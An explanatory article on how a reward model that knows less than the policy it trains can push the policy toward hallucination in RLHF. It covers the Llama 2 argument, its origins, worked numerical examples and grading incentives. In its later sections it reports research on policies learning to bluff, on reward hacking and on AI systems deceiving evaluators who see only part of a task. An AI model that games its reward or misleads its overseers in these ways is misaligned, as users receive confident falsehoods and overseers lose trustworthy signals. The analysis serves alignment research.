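# Knowledge mismatch between a reward model and the policy it trains

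## What is a reward model, and what does it mean for it to know less than the policy?

A reward model is a language model that developers have modified to output a score instead of text. They use it to train a second language model, called the policy. The policy writes an answer, the reward model scores it, and a training algorithm shifts the policy toward answers that score higher. This method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and it is one of the steps developers use to turn a raw language model into an assistant.

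The reward model and the policy both store facts in their weights, but not necessarily the same facts. A knowledge mismatch exists when one can recognize a claim as true or false and the other cannot. The main concern is that the policy could recognize a claim as false when the reward model could not. The reward model may then score a hallucination (a plausible, confident claim that is false or unsupported) above a correct answer or an honest "I don't know".

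### The training sequence

Training begins with pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) over an enormous body of text and picks up most of its knowledge of the world. The pretrained model continues text but doesn't reliably answer questions. In an example from Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a model is given a question about the capital of France and continues with more questions about capitals. Supervised fine-tuning fixes this by training the model on example answers.

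The next step is to train a reward model on human comparisons. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes the classic version, which OpenAI used for InstructGPT, a predecessor of ChatGPT. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, who ranked between four and nine answers to each prompt. It trained a reward model on rankings for 33,000 prompts, then trained the policy against that reward model on 31,000 prompts with no human labels. In that last stage, the reward model's score was the only measure of answer quality.

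Training recipes have since become more complex. Lambert describes recent ones that run many rounds of training, add reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics, and sometimes merge several specialist models at the end. Learned reward models are still used where no answer key exists. The recipe for DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model, uses them in its final stage to cover general preferences.

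### From comparisons to a score

Write x for a prompt, y for an answer and r(x, y) for the score. For each pair of answers that a person has compared, the reward model's training minimizes this loss:

−log σ(r(x, y_chosen) − r(x, y_rejected))

The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) turns the gap between the two scores into a probability that a person would prefer the first answer. Suppose the reward model gives the chosen answer 2.0 and the rejected one 1.0. The gap is 1, σ(1) is about 0.73, and the loss is about 0.31. If the scores are reversed, σ(−1) is about 0.27 and the loss rises to 1.31, so training pushes harder to correct the order. The loss depends only on the gap, so scores of 102 and 101 would give the same loss as 2 and 1. The formula also has no term for truth, so if a labeler picked a false answer because it read well, the loss falls when the reward model scores that answer higher.

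The policy's training then maximizes

E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here π is the policy, π_ref is a frozen copy of it from before this stage, and E is the average score over the policy's own answers. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the policy has drifted from the frozen copy, and is the average of log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) over the policy's answers. The number β sets how heavily drift is penalized. For an answer that has become ten times as likely as it was, the penalty lowers the score by β × ln 10, or about 2.3β points. Without such a penalty, the policy tends to drift toward text that scores well but is no good.

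*Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) sets out the exact solution to this objective. Each answer's probability under the best policy is its original probability multiplied by e^(r/β), rescaled so that the total is 1. When β is 0.5, scoring one point higher than a rival multiplies an answer's odds relative to that rival by e², or about 7.4. An answer that the original policy almost never gave stays rare unless it scores far higher than the others. So most of the harm from a reward model's mistakes comes from answers that the policy was already fairly likely to give.

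Real training only approximates this solution. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), the algorithm OpenAI used for InstructGPT, samples answers from the current policy and scores them with the reward model. It then estimates how much better or worse each answer did than expected and adjusts the policy's weights to make the better ones more probable, with a limit on how far each update can go. Best-of-N is a much simpler method that samples N answers, keeps the one with the highest reward model score, and leaves the policy's weights unchanged.

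### What a copied checkpoint brings with it

To build a reward model, developers usually copy a checkpoint, which is a saved set of weights from some stage of training. They replace the layer that turns the model's final internal state into next-token probabilities with a small layer that outputs a single number, then fine-tune the result on the comparisons. OpenAI started from its supervised fine-tuned model. Meta started Llama 2's reward models from chat model checkpoints so that they would know what the chat model knew. The procedure doesn't require the reward model to start from the same model as the policy, and a checkpoint from a smaller model or another company's model can also be trained to produce scores.

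A reward model inherits the internal representations of the checkpoint it is copied from, and training on comparisons doesn't fully erase them. Christian and colleagues trained reward models from two starting points, Meta's Llama 3.2 3B and Google's Gemma 2 2B, with identical data and settings. Each reward model scored every token in its vocabulary as a one-word reply to questions such as what the greatest thing ever is. The Llama-derived models ranked words about individual achievement higher, while the Gemma-derived ones favored words about love and friendship. The two language models already differed in the same way before any reward training. The gap between the reward models was widest early in training, then narrowed and leveled off about a third of the way through. It took roughly 100,000 comparisons or more to bring the two close together, and reward models built from a third family,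 Qwen, still differed from both after that many.

That evidence is about values, and facts may behave differently. But if a leaning toward "freedom" or "love" can persist through training on tens of thousands of comparisons, factual associations from the same pretraining probably persist too.

Even with this initialization, a reward model can know less than the policy. Its new scoring layer is untrained and has to learn from the comparisons which inherited features raise or lower a score. The network can therefore contain a representation that separates true from false claims but has little or no effect on the output. The reward model also lacks anything the policy learns after the copy is made, unless someone rebuilds the reward model. And a reward model that outputs one number can't work out a fact in writing before scoring. Some developers avoid this limit with generative reward models,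 which keep the text output and write out a judgment.

### Where the rest of its information comes from

A reward model can therefore use its parametric knowledge, meaning whatever it can draw from its weights alone, to help tell true answers from false ones. For example, the Volvo B58 is a bus made by Volvo Buses, but B58 is also the name of a BMW engine. A reward model whose checkpoint stored the fact about the bus could mark down the answer "BMW" when the question is who makes the Volvo B58.

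Human labels mostly teach the reward model what to reward, such as whether to prefer accuracy over fluency, or an admission of ignorance over a guess. They could in principle teach it facts too. If labelers looked up the B58 and preferred the right answer, the reward model could learn the fact from that pair. But 33,000 prompts cover only a tiny part of what a model learns in pretraining. The labels are also a noisy guide to what to reward. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, labelers agreed with one another about 73% of the time. OpenAI also had them put helpfulness first when they labeled training data, and truthfulness and harmlessness first only in the final evaluations.

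When it scores an answer, a reward model can also use information in its input that isn't stored in its weights. A developer can supply a reference answer, a retrieved document or the policy's written reasoning along with the answer. If the input includes a page about Volvo buses, the reward model needs no stored knowledge of the B58, only the ability to compare a claim with a text. The argument about knowledge mismatch therefore applies most strongly to the standard arrangement, in which the reward model sees only the prompt and the answer.

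### Three tests of knowing a fact

Whether a model "knows" a fact depends on how we test it. We can prompt the model to produce the fact, or show it a candidate answer and see whether it recognizes the answer as correct. We can also train a probe, a small classifier that reads a property such as correctness from the model's internal activations, to see whether the information is there at all.

In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) put these tests on a common scale. They collect many candidate answers to a question, score each one, and calculate the share of correct–incorrect pairs in which the correct answer scores higher. The Volvo question is one of theirs, tested on Google's Gemma 2 9B. The candidates included two acceptable answers and four wrong ones, which makes eight pairs.

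| Answer | Production (probability of writing it) | Recognition (probability of judging it "True") | Probe score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses (correct) | about 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo (correct) | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | about 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| BMW | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Stellantis | about 0 | about 0 | 0.002 |
| Pairs in the right order | 3 of 8 | 5 of 8 | 8 of 8 |

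In 1,000 samples, the model never generated "Volvo Buses". When asked whether that answer was true, it assigned a very high probability, but exactly the same one as for "BMW Group". The probe ranked the two correct answers highest. However, it scored all six answers below 0.5, so it would have rejected them all if used as a yes-or-no detector with the usual cutoff. It still got the order right, which is also what the pairwise loss trains a reward model to do.

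The example fits a wider pattern. Across about 1,700 questions and three open models, Gekhman and colleagues found on average 40% more knowledge, in relative terms, with the probe than with the best measure that used only output probabilities. The gap was 57% for Gemma and 14% for Llama. In 9% of questions, the probe ranked the reference answer above every wrong candidate even though the model had not written it in 1,000 tries. To keep the probe from learning the facts itself, the researchers trained it on separate questions and took care to exclude the test facts. The models were small, at 7 to 9 billion parameters, and the questions covered four relations, such as who wrote a book or who married whom.

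Larger models show a related gap. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David et al., 2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. It counted a fact as stored if the model could complete it in its original context, and as known if the model could answer questions about it in different wordings and in both directions (where did this band first play, and which band first played there). GPT-5 and Gemini-3-Pro had stored 95–98% of the facts, but failed to recall 26–34% without a reasoning step before the answer, and 11–12% even with one. In multiple-choice form, the reversed questions were no harder than the direct ones, so the models could recognize answers that they had trouble producing.

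A reward model judges a finished answer, which is closer to recognizing a fact than to producing one, so a reward model built from a copy of the policy may catch errors that the policy makes. Its scoring layer resembles a probe, since both are typically small linear layers that read an internal state, though the reward model is trained on preference labels and the probe on correctness labels. But a policy that reasons before it answers may recall a fact that the reward model misses because it scores in a single pass, so the two can be mismatched even when they store the same knowledge. Neither study tested a reward model, so other evidence is needed to determine how these effects balance out.

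### Known errors and sincere errors

The policy's false statements also differ in how they relate to what the policy knows. A known error is a false claim that the policy knows enough to recognize as false. A sincere error is a false claim that the policy's knowledge supports, such as a myth repeated many times in its pretraining text. A plain guess falls between the two, where the policy's knowledge provides little evidence for or against the claim.

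Errors on questions that a model can answer correctly are common enough to study. In *Distinguishing Ignorance from Error in LLM Hallucinations*, Simhi, Herzig and colleagues (2024) found questions that a model answered correctly six times out of six, then asked them again with altered prompts. The models got between 4% and 24% of these questions wrong, depending on the model, dataset and prompt. Prompts that contained wrong answers to other questions produced the highest error rates, but mild changes also caused some errors. For example, Llama 3.1 8B correctly named the polar bear as Greenland's national animal under an ordinary prompt, but named the Arctic fox when the prompt asked it to be factual and precise.

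Simhi and colleagues contrast these errors with cases where the model did not give the right answer in any sample. Adding an instruction to be accurate fixed between 9% and 51% of the errors made despite knowledge, and at most about 3% of the others. This supports treating the two groups differently. However, the second group reflects missing knowledge, which is not quite the same as sincere error, because a model will fail every sample whether it has no idea of the answer or has learned a false one.

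OpenAI's *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* distinguishes honesty, whether a model's statements match what it "believes", from truthfulness, whether those statements are true. It measures only truthfulness, on the grounds that nobody could determine what the model believes.

A reward model that knows exactly what the policy knows has the knowledge it needs to penalize known errors. It can't identify sincere errors from that knowledge, so any correction must come from the labels or from material it sees while scoring. But whether an error counts as known or sincere depends on the test. Gemma gives the wrong answer "BMW" 76% of the time, so the error looks sincere if we judge by the model's output, but it counts as known according to the probe. The claim that a reward model "knows what the policy knows" is therefore incomplete unless it specifies which kind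 of knowledge it means.

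## What did the Llama 2 authors claim, and where did the idea come from?

Llama 2 is a family of language models that Meta released in July 2023. Touvron, Martin and colleagues (2023) introduced the models in *Llama 2*, where they briefly explain why they built their reward models from checkpoints of the chat model. They ran no experiment to test this explanation. Parts of the idea were already several years old, but earlier versions were mostly about other mismatches, such as the one between a model and the people who write its training examples.

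### The passage and its three claims

Touvron and colleagues explain their choice in three sentences and cite no earlier work for it. They write that starting the reward model from "pretrained chat model checkpoints" ensures that both it and the chat model benefit from what they learned in pretraining. In their words, the reward model "knows" what the chat model knows, which they say prevents an "information mismatch" that could lead to favoring hallucinations.

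It isn't entirely clear which checkpoints the Llama 2 paper refers to, because a model that has only been pretrained is not yet a chat model. The difference probably matters little for factual knowledge, because Meta pretrained Llama 2 on 2 trillion tokens but collected only 27,540 example answers for supervised fine-tuning.

The passage makes three claims, and the evidence for each is different. One is that knowledge carries over from the language model to the reward model. This is nearly true by construction, since Meta kept the architecture and replaced only the output layer. But it holds fully only if the reward model and the policy come from the same checkpoint. Meta trained models of several sizes and scored answers with the best reward model it had at the time, which did not necessarily come from the same checkpoint as the policy.

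Another claim is that the knowledge survives training on comparisons. Meta made a single pass over the data with a low learning rate, because longer training led to overfitting. Such light training probably leaves most stored facts in place, though the data included over 1.4 million of Meta's own comparisons and 1.5 million public ones. Christian and colleagues found that the values of ten publicly available reward models differed depending on their base model, so some inherited traits do last. Facts may last better than values, because almost every comparison involves what makes a good answer, while very few involve a particular fact such as who makes the Volvo B58. Training probes for a set of facts before and after reward training would test this directly, but Touvron and colleagues report no such test.

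The remaining claim is that a reward model without the knowledge would favor hallucinations, though Touvron and colleagues write only that a mismatch "could" have this effect. Missing knowledge isn't enough to cause it. A reward model that can't tell true answers from false ones might score them about equally, which adds noise but doesn't push the policy toward falsehood. The reward model would push the policy that way only if it also rewarded something false answers tend to have, such as confidence or detail.

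Meta could have tested the whole argument by training two reward models on the same comparisons, one starting from the policy's own checkpoint and the other from a similar model that lacked a known set of facts. It could then have trained the same policy against each reward model and counted false statements about those facts. The paper does include two reward model ablations (experiments that change one part of a method to see what it contributes). One changes how the loss treats strong and weak preferences, and the other adds a term for spotting unsafe answers. Neither changes the model that the reward model starts from.

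### What Meta measured

Touvron and colleagues trained one reward model for helpfulness and one for safety. To test how well the models agreed with human annotators, they held out 1,000 comparisons from each batch of data and counted how often each model scored the annotator's choice higher. Guessing would give 50%. They ran the same test on two public reward models, one built on Google's FLAN-T5-XL and the other on Microsoft's DeBERTa V3 Large, and on GPT-4, which they asked to choose the better answer.

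| Scorer | Starting model | Helpfulness comparisons | Safety comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| SteamSHP-XL | FLAN-T5-XL | 52.8% | 43.8% |
| Open Assistant | DeBERTa V3 Large | 53.8% | 53.4% |
| GPT-4 | none (prompted) | 58.6% | 58.1% |
| Meta's safety model | Llama 2 | 56.2% | 64.5% |
| Meta's helpfulness model | Llama 2 | 63.2% | 62.8% |

The reward models built from Llama 2 were the best judges of Llama 2's answers, but shared lineage may not be the reason. They also differed from the public reward models in training data, and they were the only ones trained on choices by Meta's annotators. Factual knowledge probably explains little of the gap, and was evidently less useful on this test than training on the annotators' choices. GPT-4 scored 86.4% on MMLU, a broad exam-style benchmark, against 68.9% for the largest Llama 2 model, yet it agreed with Meta's annotators less often than Meta's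 helpfulness model did.

Accuracy also depended heavily on how different the two answers were. When annotators called one answer significantly better, the helpfulness model agreed with them 80.7% of the time. When they called it negligibly better or were unsure, agreement fell to 54.7%. An annotator who doesn't know a fact and doesn't look it up could easily put a fluent correct answer and a fluent false one in that second group.

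Larger reward models were more accurate than smaller ones trained on a similar amount of data, and accuracy was still rising when Meta ran out of comparisons. This is what we'd expect if stored knowledge helps, because larger models store more of it. But larger models are also better at following a long conversation or noticing that an answer has missed the point. Touvron and colleagues don't separate the comparisons that turned on a fact from the rest, so their results can't tell these explanations apart. (Whether the reward model has to be as large as the policy is a separate question, with its own evidence.)

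In the Llama 2 paper's human evaluation, annotators compared answers to about 4,000 prompts, and on factual questions they preferred the largest Llama 2 chat model to ChatGPT. Touvron and colleagues read through these results and found cases where both answers were correct and the annotators had chosen Llama 2's for its style. They warn that the results don't indicate how often either model hallucinates. If the annotators who supplied the training comparisons chose in a similar way, those comparisons did little to train the reward model to use any factual knowledge it had.

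### Drift is a different problem

Before each new round of tuning, Meta also collected comparisons of answers from the latest chat models to keep its reward models accurate. Touvron and colleagues explain that a reward model's accuracy can drop quickly when the policy starts producing answers unlike those the reward model was trained on. Meta collected comparisons every week, in 14 batches that grew from 5,561 to 249,356 comparisons.

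This problem is usually called drift or distribution shift, and it's easy to confuse with missing knowledge. If the policy's answers become much longer during training, a reward model trained on short answers may score the long ones wrongly even if it has learned every fact in them. A reward model trained on this week's answers may still not have learned who makes the Volvo B58. Fresh comparisons help with missing knowledge only when an annotator catches the false claim.

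*Fine-Tuning Language Models with Reward Learning on Policy* (2024) addresses the drift described in the Llama 2 paper. It trains a reward model and a policy in the usual way, retrains the reward model using the policy's outputs, and then trains the policy again. Its motivating example is that answers tend to get longer during RLHF. The retraining is meant to make the reward model more accurate on the policy's current answers, but it isn't designed to add facts missing from the reward model's checkpoint.

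Drift can also lead to false statements. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) trained a model to summarize Reddit posts. In one version, the reward model learned only from comparisons of the original language model's summaries, with no new comparisons during the policy's training, and the resulting policy often wrote inaccurate summaries. Each post contained everything needed to check its summary, so a lack of stored facts probably doesn't explain the errors. A drop in truthfulness during RLHF is therefore not enough, on its own, to show a knowledge mismatch.

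### Earlier attempts to keep the reward model strong

Ziegler and colleagues at OpenAI trained a 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2 in an early use of RLHF on a language model. They too started the reward model and the policy from the same pretrained model. They say they did this because a reward model needs to understand language, and they don't mention facts or hallucinations.

They also tried making the reward model and the policy a single network with separate outputs for writing and scoring, a more ambitious design than a shared starting point. They hoped that training the policy would also improve the reward model, and keep it strong enough that the policy couldn't exploit its weaknesses. One network would also take fewer resources to run than two. If the design had worked, the reward model would have had access to whatever the policy learned as soon as the policy learned it, which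 copying a checkpoint can't provide.

Ziegler and colleagues tried several times to use one network as both the policy and the reward model, then gave up and kept two. They had at most 60,000 human labels for the reward model but 2 million sampled answers for the policy. To keep a shared network good at scoring throughout policy training, they would have had to repeat the labels many times, and the reward model would have overfitted to them. In the runs with fresh labels, they retrained the reward model 19 times, each time starting from the original pretrained model instead of the current policy.

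Their summarization results also show how a reward based on little knowledge can still lead to truthful answers. The policy trained on 60,000 labels mostly copied whole sentences from its source. The researchers checked 30 of its summaries of Reddit posts and 30 of news articles and found 26 and 29 accurate, compared with 6 of 30 in each set for the untrained model. They suspect that some labelers checked for copying because it was a quick way to check accuracy. That shortcut works for summaries but not when a model answers a question from memory, because there is no source text to copy from.

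Three years later, the reasoning was still about general ability. Hugging Face's *Illustrating Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback (RLHF)*, an explainer published in December 2022, seven months before Llama 2, offers the intuition that a reward model needs about as much capacity to understand a text as another model needs to write it. It also lists successful systems that don't fit this intuition well, including OpenAI's pairing of a 175-billion-parameter policy with a 6-billion-parameter reward model. It notes that no base model was clearly the best choice for a reward model, and that developers could even train one from scratch on preference data.

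### Where the link to hallucination came from

The idea that a knowledge mismatch causes hallucination came from discussions of supervised fine-tuning, also called behavior cloning. By late 2021, people working on alignment were discussing what happens when the person who writes the examples knows more than the model. Suppose that person knows who makes the Volvo B58 and says so without hedging. A model that lacks the fact can copy the confident tone, but it has to guess the name. Over many such examples, it learns to guess when it lacks a fact and to present the guess as if it knew the answer.

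Conversely, if the model knows more than the person it imitates, it learns to copy that person's hesitation and to look things up needlessly. Developers may then underestimate what the model knows. This is usually less harmful than a confident guess, and the same model can have both problems on different subjects.

John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder who led the development of ChatGPT, brought the argument to a wider audience in a public lecture at Berkeley on April 19, 2023, which Berkeley News published as *ChatGPT developer John Schulman on making AI more truthful*. According to the technology site The Decoder, he described a language model as holding a kind of graph of facts, and fine-tuning as teaching it how to use that graph. If a fine-tuning example asks for the genre of Star Wars and the model has stored the answer, the model learns to give answers it knows. If the example asks for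 the name of the spin-off film about Han Solo and the model hasn't stored it, the model learns to answer without knowing. Both examples give the correct answer, so checking the training data for errors wouldn't reveal the problem.

Schulman expected the same thing to happen when one model learns from another's output. He thought a small model trained on ChatGPT's answers would learn to follow instructions but also to hallucinate more, because ChatGPT has knowledge that the small model lacks. Meta used a similar step to train Llama 2. Touvron and colleagues sampled several answers per prompt from the 70-billion-parameter chat model only, kept the highest-scoring one, and fine-tuned the smaller chat models on the selected answers. Before any fine-tuning, the 70B model had correctly answered 82.4% of questions in TriviaQA, a trivia benchmark, and the 7B model 65.8%. The 7B model was therefore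 probably imitating some answers that relied on facts it hadn't learned. A reward model with perfect knowledge would not have prevented this, since it would have given those answers high scores for being correct. Touvron and colleagues left the effects of this step for later work.

They did avoid such a mismatch in another part of the project. To train the chat model to stay in character through a long conversation, they needed a list of public figures for it to imitate. They had the model write the list so that it wouldn't be trained to imitate people it had never encountered.

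### Why reinforcement learning was supposed to help

Schulman proposed reinforcement learning as a remedy. He argued that example answers can teach a model how to express uncertainty but not when, because the people who write them don't know what the model knows. With reinforcement learning, the model generates its own answers and learns which ones score well. Schulman thought this could work because models seem able to tell, at least for simple questions, whether they know the answer.

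In an essay from the same month, the researcher Yoav Goldberg (2023) restates the argument in more detail. He limits it to questions that a model must answer from its own knowledge, as opposed to summaries of a supplied text or creative writing. For these questions, he argues, developers can't avoid training on facts the model lacks, because "we don't know what the model knows". Under reinforcement learning, a few lucky guesses may score well, but most invented answers are wrong and will score badly. He suggests high scores for correct answers, fairly low ones for admitting ignorance and strongly negative ones for errors, but warns that the balance is hard to get right.

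This remedy depends on a scorer that can detect invented answers, and Llama 2's argument concerns a scorer that can't. The argument also reverses the direction of the mismatch. In Schulman's account, the danger comes from a teacher who knows more than the model, while a teacher who knows less mostly makes the model too cautious. With a reward model, the danger comes from the scorer having less knowledge than the policy, because the policy writes its own answers and the scorer can't recognize the false ones. The Llama 2 paper came out three months after Schulman's lecture, but nothing in it shows whether the lecture influenced the passage.

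Unlike Meta, Goldberg proposed that a person write a correct answer to each question and that a separate model check whether the policy's answer means the same thing. The reference answer would supply the fact, so the checking model wouldn't need to have learned it.

Schulman was cautious about reward models. The Decoder reports that one of his concerns was that labelers often lack the information to verify a claim, so RLHF ends up rewarding "what's convincing, what sounds right". Building the reward model from the policy's checkpoint, as Llama 2 did, doesn't solve this problem.

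The other concern is that a reward model trained on rankings learns which answer people prefer, but gets no useful signal about how much better or more correct it is. Meta tried to address part of this by having annotators rate how strongly they preferred an answer, and using a loss that required a larger gap in scores, or margin, when the preference was strong. In the ablation, the larger of two versions of this margin raised the helpfulness model's accuracy from 79.1% to 80.7% on the clearest comparisons, but only from 62.5% to 62.9% overall. Annotators still rated overall preference, so a badly written true answer and a well-written false one could receive the same rating.

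### How the explanation became standard advice

Later teaching material presents Meta's explanation as an established reason. Stanford's *Reward Models*, a slide deck for a course on learning from human preferences, says it is "important to initialize RM from LLM", meaning to start the reward model from the language model, because the two will then have the same "knowledge" and a mismatch can produce faulty scores. The slides keep Meta's quotation marks around "knowledge" but cite no experiment. Their claim about faulty scores is also broader than Meta's, which was only about hallucinations.

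The slides leave open whether to start the reward model from the pretrained model, the supervised fine-tuned model or one that has already been through RLHF. In 2026, Christian and colleagues still described the influence of the base model on a reward model as understudied, but students would reasonably conclude from the slides that researchers had established the need for shared knowledge and only had to choose a checkpoint.

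## How would an ignorant reward model teach a policy to state falsehoods?

An ignorant reward model pushes a policy toward falsehood only if it also gives higher scores to answers with some trait that false answers can easily have, such as a confident tone, than to answers that admit ignorance.

### Answers that look alike score alike

Write φ(x, y) for everything about a prompt x and an answer y that the reward model can pick up. This includes length, tone, amount of detail, whether the answer addresses the question, and any facts the reward model can bring to bear. The score can depend only on these features:

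r(x, y) = f(φ(x, y))

Suppose the question is who makes the Volvo B58, and the reward model has no information that separates "Volvo" from "BMW". It then gives both answers the same score. Because training scales each answer's probability by e^(r/β), equal scores leave the ratio between the two probabilities unchanged. In the tests by Gekhman and colleagues, Gemma 2 9B favored "BMW" over "Volvo" by about 63 to 1. It would still favor "BMW" by that ratio after this training, even though a probe could rank "Volvo" higher.

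The reward model can still distinguish a plain statement from "I'm not sure". If it scores plain statements higher, training raises the probabilities of "Volvo" and "BMW" relative to the hedge by the same factor. Gemma assigns much more probability to "BMW", the wrong answer, than to "Volvo", so most of the answers that replace hedges would be wrong.

Similarly, if labelers liked specific answers, the reward model will score a reply higher for adding a launch year and a factory town, whether or not those details are true. The policy can then earn more reward by inventing details when it runs out of ones it knows. The correct answer may also be less attractive than a false one because it needs a caveat or contradicts what the user assumed. In that case, the reward model would score the false answer higher, even if the policy knew the correct one.

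*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) attributes part of the problem to annotators who often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones, a bias that reward models inherit. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, describes the same incentive for written reasoning. If an evaluator rewards whatever looks logical, a confident fake explanation scores higher than an admission of uncertainty.

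But bad taste in labelers isn't necessary. Confident answers can earn high scores simply because most of them were true when the labelers checked.

### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. A policy can answer a factual question with a confident statement or with a hedge. A true statement is worth +1 to the user, a false one −1, and a hedge 0.3, since it at least prompts the user to look elsewhere. If a confident statement is true with probability q, its average value is

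q × 1 + (1 − q) × (−1) = 2q − 1

This equals 0.3 when q is 0.65, so the policy should hedge when its chance of being right is below 65% and answer when it is above.

The labelers in this example check every fact and assign exactly these values. In the answers they labeled, 80% of the confident statements were true. The reward model can't tell which ones, so the best it can do is give them all the average value, 2 × 0.8 − 1 = 0.6. (For simplicity, it learns values directly here. A reward model trained on comparisons would also have to give indistinguishable answers the same score.)

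Now suppose the policy correctly estimates that its best answer to a question has only a 30% chance of being right. The answer's true value is −0.4, which is 0.7 below that of a hedge, but the reward model scores it at 0.6, which is 0.3 above a hedge. With β at 0.1, training multiplies the odds of bluffing by e³, or about 20, so a policy that started out hedging nine times in ten would end up bluffing 69% of the time. If the reward model had shared the policy's 30% estimate, the same training would have cut bluffing to about one answer in 10,000.

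In the example, the labels were correct, the reward model's average was right for the data it learned from, and the policy's estimate was right. *Epistemic Traps* (2026), a formal model of hallucination under RLHF, assumes an additional error, that the policy treats fluency and accuracy as a single scale of quality. The example shows that bluffing can increase the policy's reward without that error.

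If the labelers couldn't verify the answers either, bluffing could gain an even larger advantage. If they accepted 95% of confident statements as true, the reward model would learn a score of 0.9 for such statements, and bluffing would outscore hedging by 0.6 instead of 0.3.

Some experimental evidence supports the step where the reward model falls back on an average. *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate* (2024) reports that on unfamiliar inputs, a fine-tuned model's predictions approach the typical label of the unfamiliar examples in its training data. The average may therefore be the share of true answers among the claims the reward model couldn't check, which may differ from the share among all answers.

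### What retraining on fresh answers can fix

Developers can label the policy's current answers and retrain the reward model on them, as Meta did in weekly batches for Llama 2. Suppose the new batch is mostly bluffs, and only 30% of its confident statements are true. The reward model's score for confident statements then falls to 2 × 0.3 − 1 = −0.4. Hedging now scores higher, so the policy learns to stop bluffing.

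The reward model has learned that confident statements from this policy are usually false, and it applies this to all of them, without having learned any facts about the subjects of the questions. If the policy correctly gives an answer a 95% chance of being right, that answer should score 0.9 on average. But if such answers are too rare in the batch to change the average much, it also scores −0.4, so the policy learns to hedge there too.

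| Reward model | Score for the 30% answer | Score for the 95% answer | What the policy learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the original answers | 0.6 | 0.6 | Answer both |
| Retrained on fresh answers | −0.4 | −0.4 | Hedge on both |
| Shares the policy's estimates | −0.4 | 0.9 | Hedge on the first, answer the second |

The retrained reward model is calibrated over a class of answers, meaning that its average score matches their average value. This doesn't require knowledge of any particular case. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) illustrates calibration with a weather forecasting example from the statistician Philip Dawid. In a town where it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster who predicts a 30% chance of rain every day is calibrated, even though the forecast is useless for deciding whether to take an umbrella today.

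Smaller classes would help. If the reward model can recognize topics, it might learn that 95% of confident answers about capital cities are true, compared with 30% of those about bus manufacturers. It would then discourage bluffing about buses without discouraging answers about capitals. But it would still score "Volvo" and "BMW" alike, because both answers are on the same topic.

Further retraining may not fix the problem. Once confident statements score −0.4, the policy keeps making them mainly on questions it was already almost certain to answer. If it knows those answers well, the next batch of confident statements will be mostly true, the score for confidence will rise above 0.3, and the policy will again be rewarded for bluffing. Developers could slow this cycle by keeping old labels in the training data, but the reward model would still be averaging over true and false answers it can't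 tell apart.

### When hedging earns nothing

The example's results depend heavily on the score of 0.3 for a hedge. If a hedge scores h, answering is better whenever q is above (1 + h)/2, which is 50% at h = 0. At h = −1, admitting ignorance scores as badly as a false statement, so any chance of being right justifies a guess.

Kalai and colleagues argue that most benchmarks work this way. They consider graders that give 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, including "I don't know". They prove that abstaining is never a model's best response under such grading, whatever the model believes about the answer. This holds even if the grader has a perfect answer key. On the example's scale, hedging would score −1, the same as an error, while a guess with a 30% chance of being right would score −0.4 on average.

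Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks, and nine used this kind of grading. The exception was WildBench, where a language model rates answers from 1 to 10. They note that its rubric may still score "I don't know" below a fair answer that contains hallucinations.

OpenAI's article *Why language models hallucinate* gives results for two of the company's models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. The last column here applies the worked example's values to those results to show how much the scoring matters.

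| Model | Correct | Wrong | Abstained | Average value in the worked example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% | −0.51 |
| GPT-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% | 0.12 |

On accuracy alone, o4-mini comes out slightly ahead, despite making almost three times as many errors.

Benchmarks influence training less directly than reward models do. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), a later version of the work, argues that developers effectively optimize for benchmark scores when they choose data, architectures and algorithms. The researchers also tested a simple way to reduce hallucination on four models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5. Each model answered a question twice, checked whether its answers agreed, and abstained if they didn't. This reduced errors but also accuracy, so a developer watching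 only accuracy would reject it. When the researchers added the scoring rule to each question and gave credit for abstaining, the method improved every model's score.

Similar incentives can enter training directly when the reward comes from an answer key. The survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning makes models less likely to abstain, even on unanswerable questions. It attributes this partly to rewards that depend only on the final answer. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) changes that reward to +1 for a correct answer, 0 for "I don't know" and −λ for a wrong answer. The policy should then answer only when its chance of being right is above λ/(1 + λ), which is 50% for λ = 1 and about 99% for λ = 100. The worked example's threshold of 65% corresponds to a λ of about 1.86.

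Knowledge mismatch is therefore not the only reason a policy might learn to guess. In the original example, the policy learns to hedge on the 30% question only if the reward model has the same estimate and hedges earn enough credit. Raising the credit for hedges isn't enough if the reward model is ignorant. If a hedge scored 0.7, it would beat the 0.6 that the ignorant reward model gives every confident statement, and the policy would also hedge on questions it could answer.

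The two causes also lead to different errors. An informed grader that gives nothing for hedging still rewards a correct answer over a false one, so a policy that knows the answer does best by giving it. An ignorant reward model doesn't create this incentive, and may score the false answer higher if it reads better. Grading rules can explain why a policy guesses, but not why it would learn to make a claim it knows enough to reject.

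### Evaluators who see only part of what happened

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote et al., 2024) analyzes a similar problem mathematically. In its setup, the policy sees everything that happens during a task, but the human evaluator sees only part of it, such as a log file. The evaluator compares outcomes based on what they believe probably happened.

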